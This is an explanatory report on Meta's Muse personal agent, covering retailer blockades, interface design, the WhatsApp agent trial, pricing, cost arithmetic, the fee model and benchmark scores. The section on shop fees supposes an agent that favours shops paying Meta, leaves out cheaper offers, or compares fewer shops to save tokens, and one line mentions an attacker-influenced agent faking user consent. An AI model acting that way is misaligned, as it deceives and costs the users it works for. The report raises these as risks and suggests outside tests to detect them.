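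Money is a large part of the dispute. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads, as Herrera (2026) points out in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. DoorDash has a similar problem, which one podcast host named after the company. In an extract published as Briefly's *The DoorDash problem and the great AI browser fight*, the host says that when an agent orders a sandwich, DoorDash loses ads, reviews, loyalty programs and the chance to sell a drink with it. DoorDash then becomes a sandwich supplier that competes mainly on price.

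Other services have taken different positions:

- **eBay** changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents", according to Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*.
- **Reddit** announced in June 2024 that it would block most automated visitors unless their owners had a licensing deal, as Heath reported for The Verge at the time. Its main target was companies that collect posts to train models. An agent that reads one thread for one user is a different case, but it may run into the same defenses.
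- **Etsy** has been more open. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, through a feature named Instant Checkout. OpenAI seems to have pulled the feature back since, because Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes it as undergoing "a makeover".
- **Shopify** opened its checkout to the Muse agent in the same week that Amazon shut the agent out.

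Many smaller sites may block agents without their owners having decided to. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, introduced new default settings on September 15, a week after the Muse launch. On some pages, these block agents as well as the bots that collect training data. Cloudflare explains in *Your site, your rules* that it assumes the owners of those pages want human attention. Site owners can change the setting, but many people leave defaults as they are.

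In September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon's position has since softened a little. In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great", but in November he said that Amazon might admit them in return for a "fair exchange of value". By November 25, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal, according to Herrera's sources. The main issues were advertising and how Muse would present Amazon's search results, and both chief executives would probably have to approve any agreement.

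Meta has itself restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp, and Rinehart notes that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into those limits. This makes it harder for Meta to argue on principle that platforms should admit everyone's agents.

### The Instagram shopping tool

Meta doesn't need anyone else's permission to put an agent into Instagram, and the May report had described a separate shopping tool there. Someone watching short videos could ask the tool for a particular product, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing.

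It is unclear what became of this tool. Meta did not mention it when launching the Muse agent. The closest feature in the announcement was Muse's ability to turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta may have made the tool part of the agent, which would make sense because Zuckerberg calls shopping the agent's most common use. It may also have delayed or dropped the tool.

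## The customizable dashboard and the WhatsApp plan

Early prototypes of Hatch had a customizable dashboard that collected tools the agent had made for its user. Channel Insider gives fitness tracking and travel planning as examples. InternetUA's *Meta готує запуск нового AI-агента, який зможе діяти замість користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the August report, also describes the tools as the agent's own work. According to Crowdfund Insider, such a dashboard would make the agent more like a workspace that people return to than a single conversation. The agent that Meta released two weeks later is built around a chat.

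Several outlets called these tools "skills", which is a little confusing because in most agents a skill is a set of written instructions, such as how to compare flights for a family with a small child. A fitness tracker may need instructions too, but it also needs a program to draw the screen and somewhere to store the workouts.

### How an agent makes a trip planner

It is unclear how Meta's prototype made its tools, but the released agent has what it needs to build them. Each user's virtual machine has a terminal for typed commands, and agents can write files and run small programs, as TWiT.tv's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026) explains. Muse Spark can also write a program from a short request. One of Meta's examples for the model was a party planning dashboard made from a single sentence, according to the WaveSpeed company blog.

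Say a user asks for a planner for four days in Lisbon with a partner and a six-year-old. An agent could make one like this:

1. **Collect the facts.** The agent finds the flight and hotel confirmations in the user's email and asks about anything missing, such as the budget. It saves the answers in a data file: landing at 11:20 on Thursday, a tram tour at 3:00 that afternoon, the aquarium on Friday, $2,400 in all.
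2. **Write the program.** This can be a simple web page with a panel for each day and a running total of the costs. The page reads everything from the data file, so a new booking in the file appears on the page without any change to the program.
3. **Store it.** The agent saves the page and the data on the virtual machine, along with a note on where they are and how to add a booking, so that the model can find the planner again next week.
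4. **Set a schedule.** Every morning at six, a second small program fetches the flight status and the weather forecast and writes them into the data file. It doesn't need the language model for this.
5. **Deal with changes.** If the airline moves the arrival to 4:45, the second program starts the model. The model reads the file, finds that the family will miss the tram tour, and messages the user with two other times.

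Muse Spark can also divide research among several agents working at once. In WaveSpeed's example of planning a family trip, one agent drafts the itinerary, another compares destinations, and a third looks for things to do with children.

A finished planner takes little computing power to run because opening the page requires no inference. If the family instead asked an agent 40 times when their flight leaves, the model would have to run at least 40 times.

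But a small program can fail without anyone noticing. If the airline redesigns its website, the morning update may stop working, and the planner will keep showing the old arrival time as if it were current. A well-made planner would show when it last updated and alert the agent when an update failed, but most users could not check the code for these features themselves.

### The message thread

Axios compares the released agent's interface to a text thread. Meta promises that using it "works just like messaging another person", in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. The agent also has a web version, and a Mac app was available by mid-October. According to TWiT.tv, the Muse agent keeps one long-running conversation with each user, while chatbots usually start a new one for each topic.

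Users name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates. The TWiT.tv host called his Marshall. Crowdfund Insider's summary of the internal August memo already described much of this, and added that users would decide what the agent should watch for them and correct its mistakes. One product manager's agent, Veda, had helped to find a dog sitter, buy a Father's Day present and adjust sleep routines. The present suggests that some employees were using Hatch for real errands by June 21, Father's Day in the US, in time for Meta's reported goal of internal testing by the end of that month. Meta opened the trial to staff outside its core AI lab in July.

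The agent can remember and act on details that a person mentioned only once. In Meta's example, it suggests a menu for a dinner party and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Users can tell it to "forget" specific things. If an agent stores its memories as notes, it can delete the note containing a fact, but the same fact may remain in old messages or in files the agent has written, such as a trip planner. Meta did not explain in its launch announcement which of these copies a "forget" request removes.

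**Unprompted suggestions.** A chatbot's model runs only when the user writes something. An agent that writes first needs another trigger, such as a timer or a new email, and its model must then decide whether the matter justifies interrupting the user. In a promotional image reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, the agent offers to order costumes because Halloween is coming up. A busy parent might welcome that message, but someone without children might take it for an advertisement. The Muse agent carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" as another source of revenue. If Meta pursued them, it could profit from suggestions that lead to a purchase, and users would find it harder to tell whose interests a suggestion served. *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell's (2026) test of the agent for the design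 magazine Wallpaper, places it at the forefront of a "more immersive and intrusive" kind of AI.

The agent runs in Meta's data center, so it keeps working after the user closes the app on their phone. This matters most for jobs with long waits. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. A phone company might take two days to answer a request for a discount, and the agent can get back to the user when the answer arrives or when it needs approval for the next step.

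### What remains of the dashboard

Meta's launch announcement doesn't describe a dashboard of tools. Neither does Axios' report or *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a detailed explainer from eesel, which sells business agents. Meta seems to have dropped or postponed the dashboard, at least as a main part of the product.

The prototype's dashboard was for the user's own affairs, such as workouts and travel plans. The released app also has screens besides the chat, but they are for supervising the agent. Users can watch the agent's browser as it works, and Meta promises them a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do. Requests for approval appear outside the chat so that an agent under an attacker's influence cannot fake the user's consent. Users can also open the system files. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by eesel, found a file of standing instructions for the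 agent there, called AGENTS.md, and described the system as "impressively transparent" despite disliking Meta.

In the released product, much of that material can arrive as messages. A reviewer for Lenny's Newsletter had the agent write a morning newsletter for the family, according to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026). In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) used it in place of an RSS reader, which collects new articles from websites the user has chosen. Meta's announcement also describes the agent adjusting a training plan as the rest of a person's life changes, which is close to what the fitness tracker was for. These tasks require the same kind of scheduled work as the trip planner, but the agent delivers the results in the conversation.

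Someone who wants a trip planner can presumably still ask for one, since the agent can write and store the program. But the app seems to lack a place for such tools, where the user could find the planner again later without asking for it.

### The case for each design

The best argument for a message thread is that nearly everyone already knows how to use one. Radochia, who describes himself as slow to warm to AI, liked that there was "no intimidating blank page to fill" and didn't feel he needed a video on how to phrase requests. He recommends the product, whose mascot greets new users, as a first stop for people trying out AI. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) also found very little learning curve after a few days of testing for Engadget. Both reviewers write about technology for a living, so their ease with a new app is weaker evidence of how the billions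 of people Meta wants to reach would find it, and neither was comparing the thread with a dashboard. A thread also suits Meta because the same design works inside WhatsApp, where a screen full of custom tools would be hard to fit.

More than a year before the launch, Devi Parikh of Yutori, an agent startup founded by former Meta AI leaders, argued against relying on a chat box, telling Fortune (2025) that an agent's interface should adapt to the task. An agent ordering from DoorDash might show the restaurants it searched, the dishes it considered and a few options for the user to confirm. An agent following the news should present its findings differently, perhaps as a briefing or a timeline.

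Parikh objected to rigid web pages as well as chat boxes, so a dashboard with the same panels for everyone would not satisfy her. The Hatch prototype came closer to her idea because the agent made tools to suit its user. A trip planner can show four days side by side, while in a chat thread the aquarium booking may be 60 messages up.

A thread is probably enough for an errand such as ordering dinner. A dashboard is better for information that people return to, like an itinerary or a record of their runs. Meta's choice still makes sense for a launch, because a new user would have opened the app to an empty dashboard before the agent had made anything. That is not much better than the blank page Radochia was glad to avoid.

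### Other companies' agents in WhatsApp

The August report also described a second way to reach agents through Meta's apps, a WhatsApp platform for agents made by others. Meta expected to start testing it with a limited number of people that week.

The trial did take place. WABetaInfo, a site that examines test versions of WhatsApp, found the feature in an Android version and described it in *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents*. News coverage appeared by September 4, eleven days after the August report. Meta may have started slightly late, or the trial may have run for some days before outsiders noticed.

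To add an agent, a user opens WhatsApp's settings and chooses a name and a photo for it. WhatsApp then creates a chat and an API key, a secret code that identifies the agent. Once the user pastes the key into the service that runs the agent, the user and the agent can exchange messages. An account can have up to five agents, which can include simple bots that don't use AI. Anyone who has the key has full control of the agent, but the user can replace the key.

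Each of these agents can read only what the user sends it in its own WhatsApp chat. It has no access to other conversations, contacts or stored photos, and users cannot add it to groups. But the chats lack the end-to-end encryption that lets only the devices in a conversation read messages between people. A service run by Meta delivers messages to and from the agent on behalf of its developer, who can read them.

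The feature should appeal to people who run OpenClaw or a similar agent. According to 9to5Mac, many of them had found that connecting an agent to WhatsApp through a bot could get their accounts banned. Telegram, a rival messaging app, welcomed agents and became one of the main places to use them. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to open WhatsApp to agents, including those that compete with its own.

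Meta was also under pressure from European antitrust regulators over its limits on rival chatbots. Jungco (2026) reported in *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* that Meta agreed in March to admit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. That evidently did not settle the matter, because the EU forced Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rivals days before the test feature appeared, according to The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026). The business interface lets a company offer its assistant to many people, while the new feature lets each person connect their own agent.

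Meta's own agent keeps an advantage in WhatsApp because users can message it without creating a key and pasting the key into another service. That step is easy for anyone who already runs OpenClaw, but it will put off many of the people Meta designed the Muse agent for.

The trial reached iPhones on September 22, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026), but was still open only to a very limited number of users in certain countries. WABetaInfo thought a wide release might take some months, and WhatsApp had given no date. There has been no sign of a general release since.

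## Subscriptions and the $199.99 tier

The price in the August coverage of Hatch came from a June report in The Information, which said Meta was considering several tiers, the most expensive at $199.99 a month. The Information called this "an ambitious target" that would rival the top plans of established AI companies. The Next Web repeated the figure on August 26 and pointed out that it was 25 times the $7.99 a month Meta charged for its AI chatbot.

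The internal documents also mentioned a free version and a subscription called Hatch Plus, with five to ten times the free version's usage limits. The Next Web took Hatch Plus to be the $199.99 tier. The Decoder, summarizing the same June report, mentioned both but did not say they were the same.

Jeremiah Dillon, who works in product marketing at the software company Confluent, wrote on X that the market for a consumer version of OpenClaw at $199.99 a month was exactly zero. In a second post, which The Next Web also relays, he said he could believe each user was costing Meta that much in fees for Anthropic's Claude Opus, one of the models behind Hatch during development. This was a guess, but agents can be very expensive to run. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month by running agents at scale.

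### The plans Meta released

Meta launched the Muse agent with a free version and two subscriptions, Power at $20 a month and Max at $100. All three include a weekly token allowance.

| Plan | Price per month | Tokens per week | Phone calls to US businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million | No |
| Power | $20 | 500 million | Yes |
| Max | $100 | 3 billion | Yes |

The figure for the free allowance comes from a post by Zuckerberg at the launch, and Meta may have changed the allowance since. The figures for the paid plans are less certain. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) reports them but says they could not be independently confirmed. The agent can also make phone calls, for example to book a table or deal with a cable company's customer service. Meta began testing this feature in September and opened it to all paying subscribers in the US in November,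 according to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026).

Alexandr Wang told Axios that the "vast majority" of users should be able to do what they need for free, and that subscriptions from "real power users" help cover computing costs. A meter in the app warns users before they have to pay, according to tbreak.

One reviewer tried to use up the free allowance on launch day and failed. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* describes how he had the agent draw his portrait in code, compose a tune, and make 50 variations of the tune, each with its own animation. It also built three bad video games, a website to hold them, and an imitation of an old Mac that ran in his browser. All this took about 11% of the week's allowance, or 11 million tokens, and few people will ask for this much in a day.

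The Power plan costs a tenth of $199.99 but, if the token figures are right, offers five times the free allowance, the low end of what Meta had planned for Hatch Plus. Either Meta cut the price steeply over the summer or Hatch Plus was never the $199.99 tier. Meta also chose fixed prices, although Zuckerberg's August essay had proposed a continuous auction for extra computing power.

Meta does not seem to have introduced a plan for the agent at around $200 since then. Keverenge's article of November 13 still lists only the $20 and $100 tiers. Before an expected launch in India, The Hindu spotted prices of ₹1,799 and ₹8,999, which also correspond to those two plans, though Meta has not confirmed them. Under another brand, Meta One, the company sells subscriptions that cost from $2.99 to as much as $499 a month, the newest of which are for businesses, creators and "AI power users" (Bell, 2026,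 *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). Meta also sells monthly plans for Muse Code, its agent for programmers (Newsquawk, *Meta (META) launches monthly paid subscription plans for Muse code*).

Meta's top plan for the agent costs $100, the same as plans from two of its main competitors, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 a month for five times the usage of Pro, the plan below it, and Anthropic sells a higher plan, Ultra, to people who need more. Google has two subscription tiers named AI Ultra, and the one it added in May costs $100, according to Siegler in *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*. In June, The Decoder put the competing plans of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 to $200 a month, so $199.99 would have placed Hatch at the top of that range. Meta's and Anthropic's plans are hard to compare on value because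 Anthropic states its limits as multiples of another plan, while Meta counts tokens.

### Why agents are priced by usage

At each step, the program running an agent's model sends it the request and a record of everything that has happened so far, so the model has more to process than it did at the step before.

LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a notice from a company whose software connects developers to many models, lists Meta's developer prices for Muse Spark 1.3. A million tokens of input cost $1.25, and a million tokens of output cost $4.25. Input that the model has already processed in an earlier run costs $0.15 per million tokens, because the servers can store the results and reuse them.

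Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to collect car insurance quotes in a browser. The instructions, the list of tools and the user's request come to 10,000 tokens. Each step adds 2,700 tokens from a web page and 300 that the model writes. The model therefore takes in 10,000 tokens at the first step, 13,000 at the second and 127,000 at the last, for a total of 2.74 million input tokens. All but 127,000 of these are repeats.

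| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 127,000 | $1.25 | $0.16 |
| Repeated input | 2,613,000 | $0.15 | $0.39 |
| Output | 12,000 | $4.25 | $0.05 |
| Total | 2,752,000 | | $0.60 |

A single chatbot answer with 10,000 tokens of input and 300 of output would cost about 1.4 cents. Repeated input accounts for most of the insurance errand's cost, even at the reduced rate. Without that rate, the errand would cost $3.48. Long tasks are also disproportionately expensive. An 80-step errand would cost $1.92, more than three times as much as a 40-step one.

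If Meta counts repeated input in full, the free allowance covers about 36 of these errands a week, and the Power plan about 180. Someone who used the whole free allowance every week would use about $95 worth of service a month at developer prices. A Power subscriber who did the same would use about $470 worth while paying $20. The plans make sense only if most people use a small part of their allowance or if Meta's own costs are far below what it charges developers.

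Both are probably true. By the same calculation, the Gizmodo reviewer's afternoon of games and music cost roughly $2.40. LiteLLM also lists a much lower "contributor" price for the same model, which would bring the insurance errand down to about two cents. The name suggests that developers who get this price give Meta something in return, perhaps their data, so Meta may be selling at a loss. Because the two prices for the same work differ by a factor of 30, neither is a reliable guide to what a run costs Meta.

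With a weekly allowance, users don't have to guess how many steps an errand will take. The allowance limits Meta's costs while letting most people use the agent without tracking their usage. Unlimited use at a flat price would leave Meta with the high costs of serving its heaviest users, and charging for each errand would make people hesitate before asking for anything.

### The business model of October 21

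On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg explained how the company intends to make money from the agent. It should be free for most people. Meta would collect a fee on purchases the agent helps bring about, and he expects businesses to pay it. Subscribers would be people who want the most advanced models or extra tokens, business owners who want extra features to help their companies grow, and companies that want their staff to use the agent for work.

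The fourth part would let users connect the agent to Meta's apps to improve the "personalization and quality" of the content and ads they see there. Meta had promised at the launch not to share the agent's conversations with its ad systems, so this connection would be an opt-in exception.

Meta cannot yet collect fees from most shops. When the agent pays with a one-time card number, the shop receives an ordinary card payment and needs no contract with Meta. Stripe says its Link wallet lets the agent buy from businesses "across the internet", but Meta has no obvious way to charge those businesses. Zuckerberg said that Meta was only starting to work on the commercial side and that it would take some time.

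Part of the answer may be the Personal Agent Protocol, a technical standard for how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's own agent. Meta is developing it with Shopify, Walmart and other partners, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A shop that joined would connect directly to Meta's agents and would presumably have to accept terms for doing so. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses are wary of giving up their relationships with customers. She expects more to join once agents have shown that they can operate safely.

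Zuckerberg called the agent "very compute-intensive to run" and said that Meta expected to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. That would make the agent profitable once the new sources of income had grown. Until then, the advertising business would pay for it.

A tenfold gain in a year is ambitious but plausible. Muse Spark 1.3 uses about 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2, according to a Meta estimate reported by LiteLLM. Cutting token use to a tenth would take eight such reductions in a row, so Meta also needs to lower the cost of each token. Zuckerberg said Meta would do this by distilling its largest models, which means training much smaller ones to reproduce their behavior. He said new small models as capable as Muse Wonder were coming soon. But users may give a cheaper agent longer tasks, which would use up part of the saving.

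### What subscriptions and fees could bring in

As an illustration, if 10 million people, about as many as had set up the agent by October, each paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $2.4 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, or about $258 billion at an annual rate, so the subscriptions would add less than 1%.

Even this figure is far too high, because Meta expects most people to use the free version. If one user in twenty paid, subscriptions would bring in $120 million.

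Fee income depends on how much people buy and what share Meta takes, and Zuckerberg gave no rate when he described the model. If a quarter of users each made one $200 purchase a month through the agent, spending would average $600 a year per user, including those who buy nothing. The share of shoppers and the purchase size are close to figures he gave on the call, but the frequency is an assumption.

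| Fee rate | Fees per user per year | With 10 million users | With 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 | $120 million | $12 billion |
| 5% | $30 | $300 million | $30 billion |
| 10% | $60 | $600 million | $60 billion |

With today's number of users, fees would add very little to Meta's revenue, which included $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter. With a billion users and a 5% rate, fees would equal almost 12% of current revenue, although a billion people around the world would not all spend like early adopters in the US and Canada.

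Zuckerberg is aiming much higher than this. He said Meta's existing apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user, and that he expects the agent to earn even more over time. For a 5% fee to bring in $300 per user, people would have to spend an average of $6,000 a year through the agent, ten times as much as in the example. A household that books its travel and orders its groceries this way might spend that much, but it is a high average to expect when some users only want help with email.

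The fees also have to cover the cost of the free service. A user who gave the agent five errands a week like the insurance search would cost Meta about $156 a year at developer prices and bring in $30 in fees at the 5% rate. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same errands would cost about $16, which the fees would cover. Meta's real costs are probably lower than developer prices, but Zuckerberg's plan depends heavily on cheaper computing because without it, each new free user could add to the losses.

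### Fees from shops and the user's interest

A shopping agent should find what is best for its user, but if shops pay Meta for each sale, Meta has a reason to prefer some purchases to others. Suppose one shop sells a vacuum cleaner for $180 and pays Meta an 8% fee, while another sells the same model for $165 and pays nothing. The user saves $15 by buying from the second shop, but Meta earns $14.40 if the agent chooses the first.

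Charging every shop the same rate would remove some of this conflict. But a percentage fee would still earn Meta more on an expensive product than on a cheap one, and nothing when the agent advises someone to repair their old vacuum cleaner. The agent could also leave out shops that refused to pay, and the user might never learn that one of them had a better price.

Osmonbekov argues that when people leave the browsing to an agent, Meta gains influence over which businesses they discover and where they spend their money. Mark Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, predicts in *Meta free-agent economics* (2026) that there will be "sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants" and a percentage taken from every transaction, all out of the user's sight. He argues that an agent reveals what people are about to buy, which is worth more to sellers than what they have looked at. Neely was right about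 the transaction fees, which Zuckerberg announced less than a month later. But he also wrote that he did not expect Meta to charge for the agent, although its subscriptions had already been on sale for almost three weeks. His other predictions are one person's opinion, and there is no sign so far that the agent favors paying shops.

Meta may hold back, because it earns no fees from people who lose trust in the agent and stop shopping through it. The agent asks for approval before it buys anything, and a user who finds the same vacuum cleaner for $15 less will trust it less the next time. This incentive protects users best when prices are easy to compare. It works poorly for a hotel or a sofa, where no two offers are alike and a slightly worse choice is hard to notice. The approval request helps less than it might, because it shows the chosen item and its price but not necessarily the cheaper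 one the agent passed over.

Subscriptions align Meta's interests with the user's better, because the user is the one paying. But once someone has paid $20 for the month, Meta keeps more of the money if the agent uses fewer tokens, so it has a reason to let the agent compare three shops instead of ten. The user could at least see in the activity record that the agent had stopped early.

The most useful safeguard would be a firm rule that fees must not affect how the agent ranks products, and a notice of the fee on each request for approval. Outsiders could test the rule by giving the agent identical errands and comparing its choices between shops that pay and shops that do not. When Zuckerberg described the fees on October 21, he did not say whether they would affect the agent's choices or be visible to users. Meta did not respond to Osmonbekov's request for comment, and Stripe declined to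 comment.

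## The Watermelon model and its October target

While preparing Hatch for launch, Meta was also training its next large language model, codenamed Watermelon. The Information reported in August that Meta aimed to release it in October. On October 12, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and The Next Web identified Muse Wonder as Watermelon.

### What Wang told employees in July

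Before August, almost everything the public knew about Watermelon came from remarks Alexandr Wang made at a company town hall. Business Insider reported in early July that Wang had told employees the model was still in training and used about ten times the computing power of Avocado, the first Muse Spark. He also said it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on closely watched benchmarks, the standard tasks developers use to compare models. The software company Vasundhara pointed out on its blog that Meta had published no scores, so nobody outside Meta could check the comparison.

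The computing figure is better evidence of how much Meta was willing to spend than of how good the model was. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. Ten times as much computation could therefore mean a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. Such a model is usually better, but by much less than a factor of ten.

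The comparison with GPT-5.5 depends on details that never became public. Meta could have picked the benchmarks on which Watermelon did best, or let it reason for longer than GPT-5.5. The effort setting alone can make a large difference. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. A high score can also partly reflect memory if questions from public benchmarks ended up in the model's training data. Meta had a poor reputation on this point after Llama 4, although a former Meta AI executive denied in April 2025 that the company had trained on test sets, as Weiss recalls in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026).

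OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within days of the town hall report, and it scored 59 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, so a model that only matched GPT-5.5 would have been about five points behind the leader by mid-July, three months before its own release.

Still, the claim was probably true. By August 5, a model from Meta's smaller Spark series had matched GPT-5.5 on the index, and Watermelon, which had far more computing power behind it, is unlikely to have done worse.

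### Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3

Some coverage mistook Watermelon for the next version of Muse Spark. The two were easy to confuse because Meta released three Spark updates in the two months after Wang's remarks.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9. The company said it beat Google's latest Gemini model at coding and reasoning, but Weiss noted that Meta compared it only with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, eight points more than the first Muse Spark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The first model's score had fallen from 52 in April to 43, evidently because Artificial Analysis had since made the index harder.

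Muse Spark 1.2 followed on August 5 and scored 54, at a higher cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Meta had put much more computing power into coding and trained the model together with Muse Code. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison (2026) took this as further evidence that a model's most important ability is now calling tools over long sequences of steps, which an agent like Hatch also needs.

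Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, six days before it launched the agent. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only selected partners could use that setting at first, because Meta wanted to do more safety tests. Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*. He also explained the cheap "contributor" price, which developers get by letting Meta use their work to improve its models.

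In the same interview, Wang said Meta had "more powerful models that are in development". Siegler had already made this distinction in August, calling Muse Spark 1.2 very good but not at the frontier, and Watermelon the "actual frontier model" still to come. The Information's August report also correctly treated Watermelon as a separate release with its own date.

### Muse Wonder on October 12

Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta called Muse Wonder "Watermelon" internally and had met its October target. Her article for The Next Web gives no source for the codename, but the other evidence is consistent with it. The model arrived in the target month, and Meta says it built Muse Wonder on a larger base model than the Spark series. That would also explain the large increase in computing power that Wang described.

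Meta released two versions, and the difference between them matters for judging the scores:

- **Muse Wonder** was available to developers from the first day. Meta said it would soon power the Muse agent, initially for subscribers, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
- **Muse Wonder Full** is stronger. At launch, Meta offered it only to people who subscribed to Muse Code.

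*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder cost developers $4 per million input tokens. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $1.25. Larger models take more computing power to run, so the higher price fits what Meta says about Muse Wonder's size, though companies also set prices for commercial reasons. The cost probably explains why paying users were to get the model first. Meta said it would later use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models for everyone who uses the agent.

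Both versions are closed, as Muse Spark was at first. Constantin notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The decision affects Meta's duties in the EU, whose AI Act exempts developers of genuinely free and open models from some documentation requirements.

### Meta's own tests

Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for the two models on "personal and professional agentic tasks", meaning the best that anyone had published. Constantin wrote that the claim came without benchmarks. That is wrong, because Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the technical launch post, compares both models with rivals on a broad set of tests. Four of its themes bear on agents:

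- **Specialized knowledge.** The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, requires a model to read source documents, follow detailed instructions and produce a piece of legal work. Other tests cover finance and health. Someone who asks an agent to explain a lease needs similar skills.
- **Memory.** Meta's term Active Memory means carrying facts about the user from one conversation to the next and retrieving them when they become relevant.
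- **Persistence.** FocusBench measures whether a model keeps working toward a goal when conditions change. Meta calls this ability Active Focus. It includes trying another approach after a failure, asking for clarification and checking with the user before important actions.
- **Long projects.** SWE-Marathon tests sustained work on software, with repeated rounds of testing and revision.

Meta also tried to address a common complaint about benchmarks, that developers train for the tests and the gains disappear on other tasks. It sorted tasks into familiar ones, which it had concentrated on late in training, and unfamiliar ones, which it had not. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several effort settings and compared their scores on the two groups. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more time to reason. But Muse Wonder Full did better on them than its scores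 on the familiar tasks would predict, based on the pattern in Muse Spark 1.3's results. Meta attributes this to the larger base model.

If it holds up, this result is the most relevant of Meta's for a personal agent, because no developer can train for every combination of shops, calendars and family arrangements. But Meta decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar, and it compared only its own two models. Muse Wonder Full could generalize better than Muse Spark 1.3 but still worse than Claude or GPT-6.

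### Independent scores and the word "frontier"

Meta put the phrase "Frontier Models for Agents" in the title of its public announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). "Frontier" usually refers to the few most capable models at a given time, so Meta was making a claim about its rivals as well as its own progress.

The Intelligence Index is the best independent check, but its scale keeps changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests on September 4 because models were near the maximum score on one and developers could too easily tune them for public tests. It rebuilt the whole index on October 27. Scores from different months are not comparable, so only a model's gap to its best rival at the time is very informative.

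| Meta model | When tested (2026) | Score | Best rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | 52 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Muse Spark 1.3, highest effort | September 2 | 62 | 62 or more (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Muse Wonder | November | 44 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

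At its release, Muse Wonder Full had a good claim to the word "frontier". It was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53, according to Chen. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis published the new index, which gives equal weight to four kinds of work:

| Part of the index | Share | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | Projects of several weeks with thousands of files, automated work tasks, reasoning over long PDF documents |
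| Coding | 25% | Changes to real open-source software that its maintainers would accept, tasks in a command-line terminal |
| Science | 25% | Research tasks in a terminal, research-level physics problems |
| General | 25% | Very hard exam questions, factual knowledge and the ability to avoid guessing |

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places on the new index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next at 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored no more than 50, at least six points less than before. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Part of the change may come from different effort settings. Meta's models may also have done better on familiar tests than on new ones, since 60% of the index now comes from private tests or tests with hidden answers. Or Muse Wonder Full may be weaker at science and coding, which make up half of the new index. The total scores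 don't show which explanation is right, but they give some reason to doubt Meta's claim about unfamiliar tasks.

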